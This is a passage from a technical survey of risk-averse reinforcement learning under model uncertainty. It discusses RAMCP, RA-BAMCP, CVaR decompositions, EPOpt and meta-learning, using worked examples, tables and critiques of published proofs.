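| 0.25 | 0 to 1 | Action 1 (10/11), action 2 (1/11) | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 to 1 | Action 1 (10/11), action 2 (1/11) | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
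| 0.75 | 0.47 to 0.80 | Action 2 | 1.1, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.60 | Action 2 | 1.1, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If $p$ is the belief in model 1, starting with action 2 is worth $0.1 + p$ and starting with action 1 is worth $0.6 - 0.1p$. They tie at $p = 5/11$, where the best available plan earns least. The adversary can push $p$ down to $1 - 0.4/\alpha$, which reaches 5/11 when $\alpha = 11/15$ (about 0.73). Above this threshold, the risk-neutral plan stays optimal. Below it, the agent mixes the two plans so that both models give the same value, and the adversary gains nothing by changing $p$. So the four settings have only two distinct solutions, and the worst-case policy becomes optimal well before $\alpha$ falls to 0.4.

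Randomising helps here, unlike in the three-policy example, because the two plans do worst in different models. Always starting with action 1 guarantees 0.50, and the mixture guarantees 0.55.

### Caution that still explores

The cautious agent explores as much as the risk-neutral one, since every optimal plan in the table begins with a pull that reveals the model. But it explores mostly with action 1, which loses about the same amount whichever model is true, and rarely with action 2, which earns 0.5 in one model and loses 0.5 in the other.

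A policy can do much better in this problem by using the result of its first pull. A policy that ignored that result could average at most 0.24 under the prior, by choosing action 3 twice, and could get no more than 0 in the worst case. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues applied the same risk objective to a policy that depends only on the current state. Over 500 trials per level of $\alpha$, it did consistently worse than the history-dependent policy.

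The value of information depends on the adversary moving only once. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) presents another robust tree search, in which every combination of history and action has its own independent uncertainty set, so the adversary can adapt the model as the episode unfolds. If the bandit's adversary could choose either model afresh after every action, the agent could infer from a reward of −0.1 for action 1 that model 1 applied to that pull, but not which model would apply to the next. The best return the agent could guarantee would then be −0.2, by choosing action 1 twice. Sharma and colleagues similarly criticize robust MDPs in general because evidence that only changes the probabilities of models in an uncertainty set leaves the robust objective unchanged, so the agent has no reason to collect it.

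Sharma and colleagues describe their framework as, to their knowledge, the first to make Bayesian reinforcement learning robust to priors, but Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, had already considered an adversarial Nature that selects the prior from a set. RAMCP adds a planning algorithm and a way to tie the set to a chosen risk measure. When $\alpha$ is at or below the smallest prior probability, its objective coincides with planning against the worst of all possible priors, the problem that Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) study in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the worst prior varies with the setting, but that policies planned for it are more robust than policies planned for a uniform prior. In the bandit, the worst prior is (5/11, 6/11).

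### Fictitious play against a belief

A linear program can solve a zero-sum game directly, but its size grows with the number of strategies, and there are far too many history-dependent policies to list. RAMCP instead uses fictitious play, a method from around 1950 in which each player repeatedly makes its best reply to the average of the opponent's past choices. With $b_k$ for the adversary's average belief and $\pi_k$ for the agent's average policy, the updates are

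$$b_{k+1} = (1-\eta_{k+1})\, b_k + \eta_{k+1}\, \mathrm{BR}_\epsilon(\pi_k), \qquad \pi_{k+1} = (1-\eta_{k+1})\, \pi_k + \eta_{k+1}\, \mathrm{BR}_\epsilon(b_k) ,$$

where $\mathrm{BR}_\epsilon$ is a reply within $\epsilon$ of the best one. This "generalised weakened" version is due to Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*. They proved that in two-player zero-sum games it converges to the set of Nash equilibria, the pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The conditions are that the step sizes $\eta_k$ shrink to zero while their sum diverges, and that the errors $\epsilon$ vanish over time. RAMCP sets $\eta_k = 1/k$, which makes both strategies plain running averages.

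The adversary's reply depends only on the estimated value $\hat V(i)$ of the average policy in each model $i$. For CVaR, the reply is the belief $q$ in the risk envelope $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ that minimises $\sum_i q(i)\, \hat V(i)$. This minimisation is a linear program because the sum and the envelope's constraints are linear in $q$.

Other risk measures change the constraints, but the problem remains a linear program as long as the envelope is a polytope, a region with flat faces.

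The first rounds of exact fictitious play on the bandit, with $\alpha$ at 0.4 or below, show why the averaging matters. The first belief is the prior, and each later belief is the average of the prior and all the adversary's replies so far.

| Round | Average belief in model 1 | Agent's best first pull | Average task values so far | Adversary's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | Action 2 | 1.10, 0.10 | All on model 2 |
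| 2 | 0.30 | Action 4 | 0.43, 0.53 | All on model 1 |
| 3 | 0.53 | Action 2 | 0.65, 0.39 | All on model 2 |
| 4 | 0.40 | Action 1 | 0.62, 0.44 | All on model 2 |
| 5 | 0.32 | Action 4 | 0.44, 0.54 | All on model 1 |

The adversary's replies switch between putting all the probability on one model and putting it all on the other. Sharma and colleagues saw the same rapid switching at $\alpha = 0.25$, while the running average settled. The agent's replies also switch, and some start with action 4, which is not part of the final solution. Its share of the average shrinks with more rounds.

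For the same reason, finding the worst belief and giving it to an ordinary Bayesian planner is not enough. At a belief of 5/11, starting with action 2 is optimal, but it earns only 0.1 in model 2, whereas the mixture guarantees 0.55.

### One tree for every iteration

A straightforward implementation would run a new tree search for each new belief $b_k$, then run the resulting policy in every model to estimate its values. This would take a great deal of computation. The errors must shrink to zero for fictitious play to converge, so each search would have to be larger than the one before.

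RAMCP builds a single tree of histories instead. In every iteration it goes through all $M$ models, not just those that the adversary currently favours, because the linear program needs a value for each. In each model it simulates every sequence of $H$ actions, sampling a next state after each action. It adds a weight of $M\, b_{\mathrm{adv}}(i)$ to the count $W$ of every history that a simulation in model $i$ passes through, where $b_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the adversary's latest reply. The weight corrects for visiting all the models equally often. From the counts, the planner estimates transition probabilities as

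$$\hat p(s' \mid h,a) = \frac{W(has')}{W(ha)} .$$

RAMCP never has to discard its tree when the adversary changes its belief, because fictitious play requires a reply to the *average* belief, and the accumulated counts estimate probabilities under that same average. Each iteration adds a total weight of $M$ at the root, so after $k$ iterations $W(h)/(kM)$ approaches the probability that the actions in history $h$ produce the states in $h$ when the model is drawn from the average of the adversary's choices. The factor $kM$ cancels in $\hat p$.

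The two versions of the planner differ in how they turn counts into action values. RAMCP-F recomputes every value after each iteration, working back from the leaves of the tree to the root. RAMCP-I is faster because it adjusts the values during simulation instead. The usual proofs for such incremental updates assume that the samples come from a fixed distribution, but here the adversary's belief keeps changing, so Sharma and colleagues prove convergence only for RAMCP-F. Both versions try all action sequences. Sharma and colleagues say it is hard to characterise theoretically how the changing belief would interact with more selective methods such as UCT, a standard tree search that concentrates on promising actions.

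### What convergence promises

The theorem for RAMCP-F states that the policy $\pi_k$ converges in probability to the set of policies that maximise the risk objective. This is a strong result for a planner that relies on sampling alone, but it holds only in the limit and for the given models and risk level.

It gives no rate. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that when fictitious play is used in a zero-sum game, the gap to equilibrium always shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds, where the gap is the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted this with a game of ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed games with rates of $t^{-1/k}$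 for every whole number $k \ge 2$. Reducing the gap tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds at $t^{-1/2}$ and 10,000 times as many at $t^{-1/4}$, which their construction reaches with 20 actions per player. There is no evidence that the bandit behaves like these purpose-built games, but they show that fictitious play is not guaranteed to converge at a useful speed in general. The RAMCP proof gives no rate either. Its error bound for the value estimates has $k^2$ in the exponent, but Hoeffding's inequality gives $k$ for an average of $k$ bounded rewards. This mistake does not affect convergence, but it makes the estimates look far more precise than they are.

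A user can still measure progress during a run by bounding the optimum. The average policy's score against the adversary's best reply is a lower bound, and the score of the best reply to the average belief is an upper bound. After the five rounds in the table, these bounds are 0.44 and 0.56, and the true optimum is 0.55. RAMCP estimates both scores, so its bounds are approximate.

Convergence to a set also doesn't determine which optimal policy the agent ends up with, or whether it settles on one at all. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) describes games in which a player has a continuum of equilibrium strategies and its average strategy never settles on any of them, however the player breaks ties. The value still converges in these games, so the failure to settle matters only to someone who needs a stable policy to inspect or certify.

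The policy in the proof also differs from the one in the pseudocode. In the proof, $\pi_k$ picks one past policy at random and follows it for the whole episode. In the pseudocode, it picks an action at each history, in proportion to how often that action has been the best reply there. *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm* (2023) describes how to convert one form into the other. The action probabilities must reproduce the mixture's behaviour over whole runs, so a past policy should count at a history only to the extent that its own actions lead there. RAMCP's simulations try every action sequence and update the counts along each one, so policies that would never have reached a history also influence the action taken there. This is harmless in the bandit, because all the policies choose the same action after a revealing pull. In longer problems, the output may differ from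 the mixture the theorem covers.

### The experiments

On the bandit, RAMCP-F and RAMCP-I converged to similar values within about 2,000 iterations. Sharma and colleagues report that lowering $\alpha$ reduced the expected reward under the prior and improved the result in the worse model, as in the exact solutions. They then tested the policies for $\alpha$ = 0.25, 0.62 and 1 on beliefs increasingly far from the prior, up to a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.9, which is close to the value for certainty in model 2, $\log(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$. The cautious policies earned somewhat less reward under the prior but lost less as the prior became more wrong. By the exact calculation, the expected reward of the risk-neutral plan falls from 0.70 to 0.1 over this range, while that of the cautious plan stays at 0.55. The two plans are equal when the probability of model 1 is about 0.45, so the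 cautious plan does better if the prior of 0.60 is too high by more than about 0.15.

The second experiment simulates the treatment of a patient whose health runs from 0 (death) to 19 and starts at 3. There are three treatments and 15 possible response profiles. The first profile has a prior probability of 0.25 and the others 0.0536 each. A treatment changes health by between −3 and +3, so the first choice can kill the patient. The reward at each step is the new health level divided by 20, with a penalty of 2 for death. Sharma and colleagues used RAMCP-I to plan four steps ahead, with 500 runs of 12,500 iterations for each $\alpha$. Each iteration covers 81 action sequences in each of the 15 models, so a run simulates about 15 million sequences.

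The risk-neutral plan ($\alpha = 1$) had the highest expected reward when the prior was right, but its performance could fall rapidly as the true distribution moved away from the prior. The plan at $\alpha = 0.2$ was less sensitive to the true distribution but had a lower expected reward under the prior. The plan at $\alpha = 0.6$ was also more robust than the risk-neutral plan, and its expected reward under the prior was only slightly lower.

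These levels are not comparable with those in the bandit, because the priors differ. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the adversary can give the first profile a probability of 1, but any other profile at most 0.27. The objective becomes the worst case over all 15 profiles only when $\alpha$ falls to 0.0536, so $\alpha = 0.2$ is less extreme here than 0.25 was in the bandit.

This experiment gives limited evidence for RAMCP, because it tests the version without a proof and compares it only with a weak rival method. Sharma and colleagues compare RAMCP with planners that apply an exponential transformation to the reward, at three strengths, and find that these planners do worse under every distribution they tried. They point out that the transformation cannot separate uncertainty about the patient's profile from chance within a profile. An ordinary Bayesian planner with a flatter prior, a simple precaution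 against overconfidence, would have been a more informative rival. The simulated patients also suit RAMCP's objective. Within a profile, each treatment has one dominant effect plus a little noise, so most of the uncertainty is about the profile, and averaging out the noise hides little.

### Why the list of models must be finite

The linear program has one unknown for each model and needs an estimated value for each model. With a continuous parameter, such as a growth rate that could be any positive number, it would have infinitely many unknowns, and simulation could never estimate all the values. Sharma and colleagues state that this step restricts RAMCP to discrete beliefs. To get around this, they suggest sampling methods, which represent a continuous belief by a finite set of weighted points.

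Such a sample brings back the problem of contexts with zero probability, because RAMCP gives no protection against a growth rate between or beyond the sampled ones unless the policy happens to do well there. A longer list takes more computation, since every iteration simulates every model. It also changes how small $\alpha$ must be for CVaR to become the worst case. With 100 equally weighted models, this happens only at $\alpha = 0.01$. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) objects more broadly that RAMCP assumes uncertainty of a specific parametric form and is of limited use when the real dynamics do not fit it.

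## CVaR of the total return in Bayes-adaptive planning

A plan can score well under RAMCP's objective and still get low returns on many individual runs. Rigter and colleagues instead apply CVaR to the total return of a Bayes-adaptive MDP, so a single risk level $\alpha$ covers both the risk of a bad task and the risk of bad luck within a task.

Their example is an automated taxi. The taxi starts the day without knowing the traffic conditions and learns about them as it drives, but it can never learn to predict the traffic lights and pedestrian crossings. The direct route through the city centre is fastest on average, but heavy traffic together with a series of red lights occasionally makes it extremely slow. A delay from either cause is equally bad for a customer with a train to catch.

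### Two routes that change places

Suppose, with invented numbers, that traffic is equally likely to be light or heavy and that the taxi has two routes. The bridge always takes 20 minutes in light traffic and 30 in heavy traffic. The other route has a level crossing and takes 10 minutes if the barrier is open and 40 if it is closed. The barrier is equally likely to be open or closed, whatever the traffic. Both routes average 25 minutes.

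At $\alpha = 0.5$, CVaR of task values depends on the average duration in the worse kind of traffic. This is 30 minutes for the bridge and 25 for the crossing, so the crossing is better by this measure. CVaR of the total return depends on the average duration of the slower half of all journeys. This is 30 minutes for the bridge and 40 for the crossing, so the bridge is better by this measure.

The relevant comparison depends on how often the agent faces the same task. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that taking the expected value within each model is natural when a policy runs many times in the same environment, because the fluctuations between runs average out. This reasoning applies to a taxi company making a hundred journeys in the same traffic, but not to a passenger making only one.

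### One budget for the prior and the transitions

In its dual form, CVaR of the total return is the expected return against an adversary that may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$. Proposition 1 of Rigter and colleagues describes how this adversary can divide its changes between the task and the luck. Let $\delta(c)$ be the factor by which it multiplies the prior probability of context $c$, and $\xi_c$ the factor by which it multiplies a transition probability in that context. Then

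$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\delta,\, \xi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta,\xi}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta(c)\, \xi_c(s_0,a_0,s_1) \cdots \xi_c(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

for every context and every history. The altered probabilities must still sum to one.

In a two-step example, suppose that traffic through the centre is heavy with probability 0.2, and that the taxi then meets a red light with probability 0.5. In light traffic, the journey takes 10 minutes with a green light and 20 with a red light. In heavy traffic, it takes 30 minutes with a green light and 60 with a red light. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the adversary has a budget of 5, and the table shows four ways to use it. In each case, the adversary makes a red light certain whenever traffic is light. This fits within the budget in the first three cases and makes no difference in the last.

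| Factor on heavy traffic | Factor left for a red light | Probability of heavy traffic | Probability of red, if heavy | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (only 2 usable) | 0.2 | 1 | 28 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 40 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 43 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 45 |

The adversary's best strategy is to use its whole budget on the traffic, leaving the lights at their true probabilities. This gives a CVaR of 45 minutes, the average of the slowest fifth of journeys. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the budget is 10, enough to make both heavy traffic and a red light certain, so the CVaR is 60 minutes.

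The adversary can change only the prior and leave the transitions as they are, as in RAMCP. For the same policy and level, CVaR of the return therefore never exceeds CVaR of the task values, and CVaR of the return provides the same guarantees against a wrong prior. It also covers some errors in each model's transition probabilities, which RAMCP assumes are correct, but errors in the prior and in the transitions share a single budget.

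Proposition 1 needs one correction, because Rigter and colleagues let $\xi_c$ depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, but equality requires factors that may depend on the whole history. Suppose there is only one context, and an agent wins 0 or 100 on one fair coin toss and then 0 or 10 on another. At $\alpha = 0.625$ the CVaR of the total return is 24. To reach it, the adversary must leave the second toss fair after a 0 but make it always pay 0 after a 100. If the second toss must have the same odds in both cases, the lowest expected return the adversary can force is 25.

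### The remaining budget as part of the state

Rigter and colleagues turn this problem into a step-by-step game between the agent and an adversary. The state contains the physical state, the history and a number $y$, which starts at $\alpha$. After each of the agent's actions, the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state $s'$ by a factor $\xi(s')$ no larger than $1/y$. The next state is sampled from these altered probabilities, and $y$ becomes $y\,\xi(s')$. Once $y$ reaches 1, the adversary can no longer change the probabilities, so the rest of the episode follows the original ones. In the taxi example at $\alpha = 0.2$, $y$ rises from 0.2 to 1 as soon as the taxi meets heavy traffic.

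In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the probability of the next state is an average over contexts under the current belief. When the adversary makes an observation typical of a bad context more likely, it also makes that context more likely, so it does not need separate moves for the prior and the transitions.

The game extends a method that Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, designed for a single known MDP. Written for rewards and a finite horizon, their recursion is

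$$V(s,y) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \xi(s')\, V\big(s', y\,\xi(s')\big) \Big].$$

Since $y$ can take any value between 0 and 1, Chow and colleagues compute $V$ at a limited number of levels and interpolate $yV$ between them.

They tested the method on a vehicle crossing a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles, where 5% of moves went in a random direction. Each move cost 1 and a collision cost 40. After planning on the original map, they moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times across 20 such maps. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times, while the policy for $\alpha = 0.11$ failed only 5 times. On successful runs, the average cost was 18.9 for the cautious policy and 18.1 for the risk-neutral one. These results are better than the theory guarantees, because the theory covers only changes in the odds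 of known transitions, and moving an obstacle also changes where collisions happen.

### Why the recursion can give the wrong answer

Chow and colleagues presented a proof that this recursion finds the optimal policy, and Rigter and colleagues make the corresponding claim for the Bayes-adaptive game in their Proposition 2. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows by a counterexample that the recursion can fail, however finely one divides the levels of $y$, and lists Rigter and colleagues' planner among the affected methods.

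In the counterexample, the random first state can be read as one of two equally likely tasks, which the agent sees before acting. In task 2 it receives 10. In task 1 it can accept 0 or take a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a policy that refuses the gamble has a CVaR of 0. For a policy that gambles, the worst half of outcomes consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so its CVaR is −14. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

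The recursion is wrong because it lets the agent choose its action after seeing how much of the budget the adversary has used. If the adversary makes task 1 certain, it uses its whole budget, and the agent can safely gamble for an average of 40. The adversary does better by giving task 1 a probability of only 0.6. At that probability, gambling and refusing are both worth 0 in task 1, and the total is $0.4 \times 10 = 4$. But the adversary is only a device for calculating CVaR, so a real agent has no budget to observe. A planner that breaks the tie by gambling ends up with −14.

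Proposition 1 does not have this problem, because it evaluates a fixed policy. The proof of Proposition 2 treats the agent's actions as functions of the history alone, although the game also lets them depend on $y$. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show that the computed value is at least as high as the true CVaR of the corresponding policy, so any error is an overestimate. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy over states and risk levels is optimal from every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

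Methods that keep track of the reward earned so far avoid the problem, as Hau and colleagues point out. These use another formula for CVaR,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_z \Big\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - G,\, 0)\big] \Big\} .$$

For a fixed threshold $z$, the agent faces an ordinary expected-value problem with a penalty at the end for falling short of $z$. With $z = 10$, the counterexample correctly gives 0 for refusing and −14 for gambling. Many authors considered this approach inefficient because the accumulated reward adds a continuous quantity to the state. This is less of a problem in the formulation by Rigter and colleagues, where the state already contains the history, which determines the reward so far. The planner would still have to search over $z$.

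### Tree search with a continuous adversary

The number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, so Rigter and colleagues solve their game approximately. Their planner, Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RA-BAMCP), builds a search tree with separate nodes for the agent's actions, the adversary's perturbations and the random transitions. Each simulation descends the tree, adds a node, plays out the rest of the episode with a simple default policy and updates the average returns along its path. The agent favors actions with high average returns and the adversary favors perturbations with low ones, but both also try options with few visits.

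The agent has a short list of actions, but the adversary can choose from infinitely many perturbations. RA-BAMCP therefore starts each adversary node with one perturbation and adds others slowly, so that after $N$ visits it has about $N^{0.2}$ of them. Even 100,000 visits allow only about ten, so the planner uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which ones to try. It fits a Gaussian process to the values found so far. This statistical model gives a predicted value and a margin of uncertainty for every untried perturbation. The planner then adds the perturbation for which the prediction minus twice the uncertainty is lowest.

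Rigter and colleagues offer a proof that, if the weight on uncertainty is set appropriately, this procedure will with high probability eventually try a perturbation close to the best one. The proof has a gap. Rigter and colleagues conclude that the true value function is of the kind the Gaussian process assumes because functions of that kind can approximate any continuous function, but this does not follow. Even without the gap, the result would apply only to the choice of perturbations at one node and would not establish that the whole search finds the best policy.

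RA-BAMCP also has to calculate the exact belief at every random transition. BAMCP, the risk-neutral planner it builds on, avoids this by drawing one model at the start of each simulation. RA-BAMCP cannot use this shortcut because the adversary's permitted factors depend on the exact transition probabilities. This restricts it to priors that are easy to update, though they can be continuous, unlike RAMCP's.

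### Betting and driving

In the first experiment, the agent starts with 10 units of money and has six chances to bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units. Its return is the money it has at the end. The probability of winning a bet is fixed but unknown, with a beta prior whose mean is 10/11. In the second experiment, a car chooses among highways, main roads, streets and lanes. A stretch of highway takes 1, 2 or 18 time units, and a stretch of lane takes 7, 7 or 8. For each type of road, the prior gives the slowest outcome a probability of 1/6. Highways therefore start with the lowest expected time, 4.25 units compared with 7.2 for lanes, but one slow stretch raises the highway estimate to 8.3. The car receives 80 on arrival, minus the time taken.

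Rigter and colleagues ran each planner for 2,000 episodes, drawing the true environment from the prior each time. They compared RA-BAMCP with four alternatives: Chow and colleagues' recursion on the full Bayes-adaptive problem, the same recursion on one model with averaged probabilities, a policy-gradient method that adjusts a policy's parameters to raise its CVaR, and BAMCP. The table shows the CVaR each planner achieved at the level it planned for. BAMCP always planned for the mean.

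| Planner | Betting, α = 0.03 | Betting, α = 0.2 | Driving, α = 0.03 | Driving, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Recursion, full problem | 10.00 | 20.77 | too slow to run | too slow to run |
| Recursion, averaged model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Policy gradient | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| BAMCP | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

Planning with the averaged model gives zero because it ignores uncertainty about the task. That model fixes the probability of winning at 10/11, so losing six bets in a row has a probability below one in a million. Under the actual prior, the probability is about 1.9%, because a first loss makes a bad game much more likely and lowers the estimated chance of winning the next bet from 91% to 45%. These losing runs make up much of the worst 3% of outcomes. The full recursion avoids them and ends with exactly 10,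 the amount an agent keeps by never betting.

RA-BAMCP's advantage is clearest in driving at $\alpha = 0.2$. In betting at that level, its score is within 1.5 points of those of the other three risk-averse methods, with standard errors of about 1. In driving at $\alpha = 0.03$, the policy gradient did slightly better after about ten hours of training, whereas RA-BAMCP needs about four minutes of computation per episode. On the betting game, the full recursion took 8,600 seconds, compared with 18 to 79 seconds per episode for RA-BAMCP. The full recursion is a useful comparison, but its scores may not be optimal, given the counterexample by Hau and colleagues.

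Caution reduced the average return. In driving, BAMCP averaged 50.2, while RA-BAMCP averaged 38.3 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 29.6 at $\alpha = 0.03$. Rigter and colleagues also replaced Bayesian optimisation with random perturbations and doubled the number of simulations. In driving, this lowered the CVaR from 23.5 to 16.1 at $\alpha = 0.03$, but only from 27.8 to 26.8 at $\alpha = 0.2$.

Both experiments used a correct prior, so they measured how well the planners handle bad draws from a known distribution. They did not test how the planners perform with a wrong prior, which the RAMCP experiments did test. The flaw in Proposition 2 does not invalidate the measured returns, because these come from running the policies.

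### Risk applied at every step

An agent can also apply a risk measure at each step, to the value of what comes next, rather than once to the total return. The adversary then gets a new budget at every step. With CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ in the taxi example, the adversary can multiply the probability of heavy traffic by 5 and then apply another factor of 5 to the lights. This makes the worst journey certain, so the value is 60 minutes, compared with 45 when CVaR is applied once. Over six steps, the combined factor on a history can reach $5^6 = 15{,}625$. Chow and colleagues cite earlier work showing that applying risk at each step is equivalent to a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set.

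A risk measure is time-consistent if its ranking of plans never reverses merely because time has passed, so an agent using one will not want to revise its plan. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that apply a one-step measure repeatedly. CVaR of the total return is not one of them. In the taxi example at $\alpha = 0.2$, the slowest fifth of journeys all take place in heavy traffic. Once the taxi finds that traffic is light, its original objective ranks all journeys of up to 30 minutes equally, but a new CVaR calculation for the remaining journey would not. Rigter's thesis shows that several policies can share the best CVaR, and proposes choosing the one with the highest expected return.

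The per-step approach can also target uncertainty about the model alone. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes a distribution $\mu_{s,a}$ over transition models for each state and action, and applies a coherent risk measure $\rho$ to the expected next value under each model. For rewards, the update is

$$\mathcal{T}^\pi Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \rho_{p \sim \mu_{s,a}}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p,\, a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] \Big),$$

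where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. By the dual form, the risk term equals a minimum over an ambiguity set of distributions over models:

$$\min_{\beta \in \mathcal{B}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p,\, a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] .$$

This makes the update a distributionally robust Bellman operator, which assumes the worst distribution in a set at each step. Repeated updates converge, and the agent can compute them from sampled models without training an adversary. The update averages over the randomness within each model, as RAMCP does, but here the ambiguity set is rectangular.

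Bayesian risk MDPs use the agent's current posterior as the distribution over models. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) takes a quantile over this posterior and computes the optimal values with a Bellman equation. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) show that the Bayesian risk approach tends to underestimate a policy's true value. The underestimate grows with risk aversion and shrinks as the agent gathers data, so the agent becomes less cautious as it learns, even at a fixed risk level.

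## Meta-reinforcement learning on the worst tasks (RoML)

RA-BAMCP can need minutes of computation per episode, and it works only with beliefs that are easy to update exactly. Meta-reinforcement learning does most of the computation in advance, by training a neural network on many simulated tasks. At deployment, the network only has to process its history and choose an action. The trained network is a meta-policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s,h)$ with parameters $\theta$. Because it takes the history $h$ as an input, it can learn to infer the task as an episode unfolds.

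Standard meta-reinforcement learning maximises the average task value over a distribution $D$ of training tasks. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, maximise CVaR instead:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(J(\pi_\theta;c)\big), \qquad c \sim D .$$

This is the same objective as RAMCP's, except that the training distribution replaces the prior. Unlike RAMCP, a network can also handle contexts that vary continuously, such as a robot's mass.

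### EPOpt and the worst runs in a batch

Training on the worst of a set of sampled environments predates RoML. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot whose mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia were uncertain. In each iteration, the algorithm draws 240 combinations of these parameters, runs the current policy once with each, and updates the policy using only the fraction $\alpha$ of runs with the lowest returns. Starting with a small $\alpha$ made learning unstable, so *EPOpt* used all the runs for the first 100 iterations and the chosen fraction for the next 100.

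They then tested the policies on a grid of parameter values:

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with the most likely parameters | 1710 | 1140 | 352 | 414 |
| EPOpt, α = 1 | 3224 | 1060 | 1198 | 1354 |
| EPOpt, α = 0.5 | 3122 | 1009 | 984 | 1196 |
| EPOpt, α = 0.1 | 3063 | 579 | 1618 | 2848 |
| EPOpt, α = 0.05 | 2889 | 502 | 1662 | 2633 |

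Most of the gain in average return came from training on many models rather than one. Concentrating on the worst tenth of runs then more than doubled the 10th percentile and reduced the mean by only 5%. The intermediate level $\alpha = 0.5$ did slightly worse than $\alpha = 1$ at both percentiles, so more cautious training didn't always improve the tail.

The EPOpt policy takes only the current state as input, so it cannot accumulate evidence about the robot's mass during an episode. The algorithm learns about the task between episodes, when it updates its distribution over parameters by Bayes' rule and trains a new policy. In one test, the true mass and friction were far from the initial distribution, and EPOpt found a good policy after 11 episodes on the target robot. Ordinary training from scratch would have needed more than 20,000 episodes, although this comparison leaves out EPOpt's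 simulated runs.

### How a critic can reverse the gradient

EPOpt and the algorithms by Greenberg and colleagues use policy gradients, which make actions more likely when they lead to good returns. To reduce noise, these methods subtract a baseline $b$ from each return, usually the expected return predicted by a second network called the critic. The baseline does not affect the average gradient when the objective is the mean return, but it does when the objective is the CVaR of the return in a single MDP.

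Suppose a driver takes a fast route with probability $p$ and a careful route otherwise. The careful route always earns 10. The fast route earns 20 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. At $p = 0.5$, the returns 0, 10 and 20 have probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, with a mean of 13. The quantile at $\alpha = 0.3$ is 10 and the CVaR is 6.7. Driving fast more often makes zero returns more common and lowers the CVaR, so its gradient with respect to $p$ should be negative.

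The usual estimator keeps the runs at or below the quantile and multiplies each return, minus the baseline, by the rate at which its probability changes with $p$:

| Return | Change in probability per unit of $p$ | Contribution with $b = 10$ | Contribution with $b = 13$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | −2 | −2.6 |
| 10 | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| 20 | +0.8 | discarded | discarded |
| Total | | −2 | +0.4 |

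The total has the right sign when the quantile is the baseline, and dividing it by $\alpha$ gives the exact gradient of −6.7. When the baseline is the critic's prediction of 13, the sign is wrong, and training would make the driver less careful. If the estimator kept every run, the three rates of change would add up to zero and the baseline would cancel. But the estimator drops the runs that earned 20, and the remaining rates add up to −0.8, so the choice of baseline changes the result.

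The correct gradient for a single MDP is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \mathbb{1}\{G \le q_\alpha\}\, (G - q_\alpha) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big],$$

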